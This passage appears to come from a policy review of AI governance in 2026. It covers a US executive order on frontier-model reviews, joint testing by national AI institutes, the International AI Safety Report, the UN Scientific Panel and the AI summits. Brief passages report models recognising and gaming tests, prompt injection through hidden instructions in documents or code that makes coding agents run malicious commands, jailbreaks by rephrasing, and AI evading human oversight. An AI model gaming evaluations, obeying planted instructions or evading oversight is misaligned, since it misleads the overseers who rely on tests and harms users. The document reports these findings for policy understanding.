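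On 2 June 2026 President Trump added a second process by executive order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) has a leading role, while the director of NIST is only one of the officials the agencies consult. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. Because the threshold is based on cyber ability, a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might not qualify.

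A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The order's wording, as Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, puts this period before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government can choose together. News reports often describe it instead as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days would still be much longer than the one-week windows CAISI had for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but a developer can offer less time or no access. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

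The White House announced in August that the framework for these reviews was ready, but did not publish it. Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed it in Washington on 4 August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

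Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. There may be good reasons to keep the tests and cyber thresholds secret, since an adversary could learn from them, but the government also withheld the documents that name the trusted partners and the legal basis for the framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether a company took part, how long it gave the reviewers or what standard they applied.

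The government had already dealt with several models case by case. Forlini reports that in June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by putting them under export controls, and worked with the company on security before they became available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. These cases show that the American government can hold up a release in practice, though it did so through export controls rather than the voluntary review.

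CAISI changed its name again after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). It is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although most of its published work carries the older name. Its job is to be the industry's main government contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence.

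The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task the Commerce Department gave it in June 2025. It therefore measures the dangers of American models while defending their makers' interests abroad. UK AISI's published mission does not combine these roles.

### The Network and its joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the early AI summits and held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, whose developers make the leading open-weight models, is not a member.

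In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift from a narrower focus on safety institutions towards rigorous, comparable measurement. The new name fits the work the Network had done since its first exercise.

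In a November 2024 pilot, teams from the United States, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. They knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models, but they wanted to compare procedures. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), all three teams gave the model GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples. Singapore at first measured 89.9% correct, while the final American and British figures were 96.4% and 94.8%.

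The teams shared their code and records to find out why. They traced the differences to how their programs extracted answers from the model's text and how much text they allowed the model to write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. An institute working alone might have mistaken the lower figure for the model's true performance and published it.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The US team told the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving the prompt. Its score was 82.7 on a measure that combines precision and completeness, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. All three scores are valid, but they measure the model's performance with different amounts of help, so a reader comparing two institutes' results needs to know how much effort each put into helping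 the model perform well.

The American team also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap. The members concluded that they should involve native speakers in future tests.

In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. They tested whether models that appear safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025), the participants also wanted to make such tests more consistent and their results more trustworthy. Japan AISI lists the evaluation report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, in its *Evaluation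 reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*.

In July 2025, the same nine members then tested AI agents, which plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls the exercise the Network's largest to date. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The organisers tested one open-weight and one closed-weight model, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". Two other models graded the results, and people who knew the languages reviewed the grades.

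The agents often behaved unsafely. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for Model A and 35% for Model B. The overall rate in English was about 40%, only slightly higher than in other languages, and for some kinds of task the English rate was lower. In an earlier exercise that used conversations, the highest pass rates were about 99%. Agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, but the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the size of the drop is not very informative.

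Automated grading was a serious weakness. One grading model disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages the models were more lenient than the reviewers because they missed nuances and inconsistencies in the agent's behavior. Errors of that size could easily hide a small difference between languages. The participants concluded that grading models could show the general direction of results but could not yet replace human reviewers.

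The UK led the cybersecurity part. Testers from the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks, ten times per task, and then changed one setting at a time. One model became less accurate as they increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

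The participants warned that this last result might not hold for stronger models. A year later, UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing effort did change how capable agents appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the frontier seemed to move. A limit that was adequate for 2025 models could make 2026 models look weaker than they are.

The testers also read the agents' records and found that the agents had run into bugs in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, which stronger models would probably have found, but some of the failures may have been due more to the bugs than to the models.

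No fourth exercise since July 2025 appears in UK AISI's list of publications, up to late October 2026, or in the American centre's. The Network has instead turned the lessons of the earlier exercises into guidance. In February 2026 it published a list of key practices and open questions, and in July it completed its first best-practice document, for third-party evaluators. The document covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's abilities, and log and debug a test, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members plan to work on agents next. The Kimi K3 test in July 2026 was a bilateral project of the British and American institutes.

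### Whether a joint test has influenced a release

No published account links any of the Network's exercises to a decision to release a model. The pilot used a model that Meta had already released. In the agent exercise, the organisers withheld the models' names and ran public benchmarks, so readers could not use the results to judge a particular product. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) states that the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

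The British and American institutes have come closer with their bilateral work. They designed their 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 as pre-deployment evaluations, so the results could have affected the releases, though there is no public evidence that they delayed or changed either one. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. Moonshot still had time to reconsider publishing them, but the institutes had no agreement or legal power that would have required it to do so, and their report does not mention any response from the company.

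## International scientific reports on AI risk

Most governments cannot test frontier models themselves, so they rely on summaries of others' findings. Two international efforts produce such summaries. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit and has had two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

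### How the Safety Report is made

At Bletchley, 30 countries agreed to build a common understanding of frontier AI risks through an independent international report. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it and placed the secretariat in what is now UK AISI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain will keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home for it. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, now shares the secretariat's work.

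The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, published in February 2024, set out the rules for the first report. The government planned to review them before later editions. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and makes the final decisions on scope, content and wording. Governments have a smaller role. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice during the work on a report and comments on drafts. The UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now also nominate one member each.

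Governments choose their own nominees for the *International AI Safety Report*, and those nominees have had very different professional backgrounds. According to the UK government's membership list, China's nominee in July 2025 was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The American nominee was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and Japan's was Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony.

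If the advisers disagree about a draft, the chair and the secretariat first look for a text that everyone can accept. If they fail, the chair decides. The advisers then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government can therefore record its dissent through its nominee, but it cannot remove a sentence. The rules also require the writers to state where experts agree, where they disagree, and why they disagree. Writers may use high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for peer review.

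The rules also bar policy recommendations. This makes it easier for governments that regulate AI very differently to contribute advisers to the same report, since none has to endorse another's laws. However, a minister can learn from the report that safeguards have gaps but not what to require of companies.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the advisory panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies commented on a full draft. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses. The UK government says that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition. It also says that industry leaders gave valuable input, which the writers included where needed, and the two statements are consistent only if "influence" means the power to decide.

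### Two editions and two updates

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The full edition covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and which techniques can reduce them. Its subjects included bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

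The writers soon found a yearly report too slow, so they added shorter Key Updates to give policymakers timely evidence, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The first update, on new capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025). The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. The Australian government counts only these two in *Second key update* (2025), a page it revised in June 2026.

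The February 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the UN Panel was going to examine AI's wider impact. It used evidence published before December 2025.

Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Within a year, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish had grown from those that take a person under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. Much of the improvement came from techniques applied after initial training and from letting models compute for longer before answering. Performance was uneven, and systems that could answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. At least 700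 million people used leading systems every week, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than 10% of people used AI. The team thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically.

The evidence was much stronger for some risks than for others. Criminals were already using AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, although systematic figures were scarce. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from this ability. Concern about biological weapons came largely from inconclusive tests. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such weapons. It was also hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials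 still held novices back.

The team also considered loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas. The finding that they lacked these abilities is less certain than it sounds, because evidence about what models cannot do comes largely from tests, and models were increasingly recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them.

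Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become harder for attackers to get harmful answers out of a model, though rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps still sometimes worked. Using several layers of safeguards made a system more robust, but open-weight models remained harder to protect than closed ones.

### The UN Panel and the vote on its members

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the UN Panel without a vote. The United States did not ask for one, but that same day it forced a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

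Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the Secretary-General recommends the Panel's 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel.

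The United States objected when the list of Panel members reached the General Assembly on 12 February 2026. Its representative called the Panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and requested a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

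The United States also disappeared from the Safety Report's advisory panel at about this time. The panel still had members from 30 countries in November 2025, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025). When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) announced the new edition in February, they counted 29 nominating countries. The edition's list of contributors includes China but not the United States, and gives no reason for the change. American researchers still took part, and the writers included staff of Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

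| Step | Support from states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, January 2025 | 30 countries on the advisory panel | On the panel | On the panel |
| UN resolution, August 2025 | Adopted without a vote | Did not ask for a vote | Supported it |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | 29 countries on the advisory panel | Not on the panel | On the panel |
| UN appointments, February 2026 | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Voted against | Voted for |
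| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Two American members | Two Chinese members |

The two Americans on the UN Panel, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, do not speak for their government, and neither do the Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang. The Panel therefore has American expertise despite the US government's opposition. But that opposition makes the government with the most influence over leading developers less likely to act on the Panel's findings.

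### The Panel's preliminary report

The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They had about three months to write their first report, and met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July and covers benefits as well as risks in seven fields, including AI science, agriculture, jobs, human rights and child safety.

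The Panel found that capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models answered about 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The length of certain software tasks that leading agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months. Agents were also easy to subvert. Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

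Much of the report concerns who controls the technology. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The Panel observed that these companies largely design their own safety tests and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. It concluded that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

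The Panel was more worried about loss of control than Bengio and colleagues had been in February. It wrote that the risk grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. The two assessments are compatible, because the February judgement was about what existing systems could do, while the Panel's in July was about the trend.

With its wider scope, the Panel covered harms that the Safety Report had left out. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a message to a patient. The Panel also listed questions it could not answer with confidence, such as how much AI raises the danger of deliberately created pandemics, how it will affect employment, and whether existing rules for AI work. It found over 40 types of governance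 instrument, but few came with measurements of their practical effects.

The members decided that limiting their work to non-military AI also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. The report therefore covers private groups seeking a pathogen but not state weapons programmes.

The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it came close when it wrote that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies build safer systems and called a UN-based platform a promising option for regular talks between developers, states and scientists. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who is not under that restriction, went further at the launch. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said, according to UN News (2026).

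The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year and has no power to regulate. It will next meet in New York in May 2027, according to the report's web page. The co-chairs of that meeting must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. This gives the Panel's work a route into negotiations between states, which the Safety Report lacks.

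### Three ways to settle the wording

When the UK government announced the Safety Report's principles, it said they were inspired by good practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. But it left out the IPCC's most distinctive step, government approval of the summary for policymakers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments help set the IPCC's questions, review drafts and approve this summary. Delegates go through it line by line, while the scientists remain responsible for the much longer assessment behind it.

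A government will find it awkward to dispute a sentence it has already approved, so negotiators can start from an agreed set of facts. But approval takes time and lets every delegation press for softer wording. That pressure could be especially strong with AI, because companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and both governments would be negotiating descriptions of their own industries.

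The Safety Report avoids this by giving the final decision to Bengio. The team can finish quickly, keep a clear sentence that a government dislikes, and print the objection beside it. The process can also continue without a participant, as it did when the United States left the list. But no government has accepted the findings as its own, and readers have to trust how Bengio chooses writers and settles disputes. A less respected chair, or one with closer ties to a developer, could produce a very different report under the same rules.

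Governments do not approve the UN Panel's reports, and no chair has the final say. The secretariat, coordinated by Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Gill, may support the work but not direct it, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations. The staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on content and to the UN on administration. The Panel's mandate comes from the whole General Assembly, but no state can edit its text. The Panel has no public method for settling disputes. In February, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure. The July report only describes its text as a "broad consensus" that no member need endorse in full.

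States also have some influence over the Panel. They appoint its members, and in 2027 the Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue. Members who want the Panel to survive have a reason not to offend too many governments, even though no government can change their text.

Before the Assembly settled the design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise. An advisory council would have approved the final report by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority, which could also have amended the wording. The compromise was meant to win political support without letting a single objector block publication. But it would also have allowed a large majority to rewrite a scientific finding, and if that majority was wrong, a footnote recording dissent would have done little to correct the error.

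### Disputes over evidence, experts and scope

A week after the UN report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed criticism of it, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel. Tucker and colleagues objected that the Panel warns against developers assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this.

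The passage on Claude Mythos Preview supports the critics. It relies mainly on Anthropic's own account and a post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and it leaves out the tests that UK AISI had published in April. The charge is less fair to the report's figures on AI progress over time. Several of these come from METR and the research group Epoch AI, which do not build frontier models, though METR depends on developers for access. The Safety Report also takes much of its evidence that state-linked attackers use AI from the AI companies' own security analyses. Neither report's writers test models, so they can compare and question company evidence but often cannot replace it.

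Tucker and colleagues also accused the Panel of smoothing over disagreement. Its treatment of elections is a good example. The Panel refers in one chapter to documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by AI-generated deepfakes without mentioning that the claim is contested, although it acknowledges in another that experts dispute how far AI was to blame in recent cases. The Panel handles economic disputes better. It reports both a roughly 15% relative fall in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect, and it gives economic growth forecasts that differ by a factor of ten.

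The choice of experts matters because the experts also set the priorities. Tucker and colleagues thought the Panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk over harms from systems already in use, and that this emphasis reflected the research interests of some prominent members. The page counts do not fully support this criticism, since the chapter on security and the chapter on human rights and democracy are both three pages long. But frontier AI dominates the opening chapters, and the Panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects.

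The Panel's funding and its members' personal interests raise a related concern. The Panel names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money originally came from technology, but it does not publish the amounts or conditions. Members have to disclose their interests to the UN, which presents this as a safeguard of impartiality, but the public cannot see the declarations. Tucker and colleagues stressed that they had no evidence of capture and asked for published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding. Publishing the declarations would take little effort and would let readers judge for themselves.

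The two bodies also share people and sources. Besides Bengio, the overlap includes UN Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee to its advisory panel in July 2025. Gill was the UN's nominee. The Panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for its central idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk either acting too early on weak evidence or waiting until it is too late. Agreement between the two reports therefore does not amount to two independent confirmations.

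The United Nations says the Panel complements existing work because it is a permanent scientific body that draws members from every region and makes its assessments available to all member states. It also contrasts the Panel with one-off reports, but this is less persuasive because the Safety Report has appeared regularly since 2024. A better argument is that the two cover partly different subjects. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Safety Report to frontier risks, while the Panel took on development, languages and children's rights, although both still cover agents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

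The Panel's report is broad partly because it needed wide support. Developing countries made capacity-building and a fair share of AI's benefits their priorities in the UN negotiations, and China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. A report confined to catastrophic risks would have offered many developing countries little. But the Panel had to fit everything into about 45 pages, and the report shows small signs of haste. For example, the summary and the economics chapter give different starting years, 1945 and 1940, for the same statistic about new kinds of job. As of July, the Panel planned to cover single subjects, such as child safety, in more depth in thematic briefs.

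## What the AI summits agreed, from Bletchley to New Delhi

UK AISI, the Network and the *International AI Safety Report* all go back to the first two AI summits, at Bletchley in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Governments met again in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, and will meet next in Geneva in June 2027. At Bletchley, they jointly warned of catastrophic harm from AI. The New Delhi declaration contains no such warning, which may mean the summits have drifted away from safety.

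### What a summit can and cannot do

A summit can set an agenda, commission work and get governments and companies to make public promises, but it cannot make law. A government that signs a summit declaration can later ignore it without breaking any legal duty.

The summit series has no permanent staff and no formal way of choosing a host. In practice, the previous, current and next hosts form an informal group of three, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), in which the Swiss departments for communications (UVEK) and foreign affairs (EDA) made their case for a Geneva summit. Switzerland declared its interest at Bletchley and again in Paris, then had to wait for India to agree.

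Each host also pays for its own summit. According to the Swiss departments UVEK and EDA, Britain spent about 43 million Swiss francs and France 13 million euros before security costs. Hosts expect to benefit in return. The departments wrote that France had used its summit to present itself as a centre of innovation. They also listed what Switzerland could gain, including publicity for Swiss AI research and a stronger position for Geneva, which risked losing UN work on digital policy to New York.

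A new host can therefore change the agenda, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the last summit's promises were kept. Work continues between summits only if a government, a company or an existing organisation takes it on.

### Bletchley, November 2023

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They said this harm could come from intentional misuse or problems of human control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

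In the Bletchley Declaration, countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ. They set no thresholds or deadlines. The declaration matters mainly because it is still the only summit text in which the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both accepted a warning about catastrophic harm. China stayed out of the Seoul texts, the United States did not sign in Paris, and the New Delhi text that both endorsed has no passage on severe risk.

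On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China did not take part. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that someone other than the developer tests frontier models made in their countries, before and after release. They also planned to share results, when it was safe, with other countries where a model would be available.

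The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the outcome more boldly than the statement itself, saying that participants "agreed to state-led testing" of upcoming models before release. In the statement, they only "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and wrote that tests "should" take place before and after release. The statement contained no dates, no minimum period of access and no consequence for a company that refused. Three years later, British testers still depend on developers' consent.

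Besides signing texts at the Bletchley summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute there. The institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that Britain also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Both projects had money and staff from the start.

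The participants postponed their most ambitious ideas to the summits in South Korea and France. Several wanted to give voluntary commitments a legal basis eventually. Others suggested that governments might presume some models dangerous until the developer proved them safe, perhaps above a certain level of capability. They also discussed government testing early in training, limits on how often a system may fail, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. None of these proposals became a commitment in the later summit declarations.

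### Seoul, May 2024

Governments agreed to three texts in Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and an annex, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three.

In the Seoul Declaration, leaders at the second summit called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", so the agenda was already growing. In the annex, they set out an ambition to build an international network for AI safety science, whose members might exchange information about models, create tests together and monitor safety incidents. This became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

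The ministers' statement contains the most specific language on severe risk in the whole series. It gives two examples of abilities that could make a model a severe risk:

- meaningful help to non-state groups in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons
- evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying itself and adapting without permission.

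The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and wanted proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit nine months later. Shared thresholds could have given governments a common standard for judging company policies. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the plan as a firm pledge, under the heading "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks", but the ministers' own wording was weaker, stating only "the ambition of developing proposals".

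China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil, which had been at Bletchley, is also missing from the list of countries that joined. China's absence limited the reach of the more detailed text most, because Chinese developers were building capable models of their own.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to set their own risk thresholds. Governments never published shared thresholds in a later summit declaration, so the companies had no common government standard to meet.

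### Paris, February 2025

France changed the name from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair. Participants came from over 100 countries. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, jobs and environmental sustainability. One of the six includes the words "safe, secure and trustworthy", along with "open" and "inclusive".

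One short paragraph deals with safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", chiefly from false and misleading content. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready by then.

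At the Paris summit, nine countries founded a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, to support shared data, open tools and training. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use, and backed a network of observatories to study its effect on jobs. They reaffirmed their commitment to the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the UN had already planned. That support has some bearing on frontier risk because the Panel later examined loss of control.

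China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. ThePrint reported that 58 countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union. The French list has 58 country entries but includes Estonia twice, so the correct number is 57.

The two governments that did not sign gave different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The United States explained its refusal mainly through Vice-President JD Vance's speech to the summit. Vance objected to the whole direction of international rule-making. He warned against excessive regulation and, according to UVEK and EDA, stressed that his government would do everything to defend American leadership in AI. Counting Britain's refusal as a vote against safety would misrepresent it, since Britain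 objected partly that the text contained too little about security.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, which was the first in the Global South. It had seven themes: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. The summit also served to attract money. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the accompanying boost at $200 billion.

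*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development as endorsers. Other counts range from 88 in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, perhaps because some endorsements arrived late. No earlier summit text had such wide support. The endorsers include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran and Israel.

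The New Delhi declaration also makes very few demands, and it does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" describes a better understanding of "potential security aspects" as important and recognises the value of technical solutions, suitable policy frameworks and "industry-led voluntary measures". Several participants at Bletchley had expected such voluntary measures to need a legal basis eventually, but governments in New Delhi endorsed them without suggesting that law should follow.

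India's new projects were mostly shared resources. One, the Trusted AI Commons, will collect technical tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. This could help a country that wants to test AI systems but has no institute of its own. Others cover scientific research, retraining workers and spreading successful uses of AI. The signatories repeatedly call the projects voluntary and mostly "take note" of them, which commits nobody to pay or take part.

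The United States could endorse the New Delhi text without accepting any outside check on American companies. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because its complaint about the Paris text, that it lacked detail on security, applies at least as well to this one.

### Did the summits drift away from safety?

| Summit | Who joined | Severe risk in the text | Main work started |
|---|---|---|---|
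| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the US | Catastrophic harm from misuse or problems of control | UK AISI; scientific report; plan for testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU. China in neither | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight; plan for thresholds | The Network; company commitments |
| Paris, 2025 | 57 countries, including China but not the US or UK, and several organisations | None | Public-interest AI platform; work on energy and jobs |
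| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, including China, the US and the UK, and two organisations | None | Voluntary platforms and guides |

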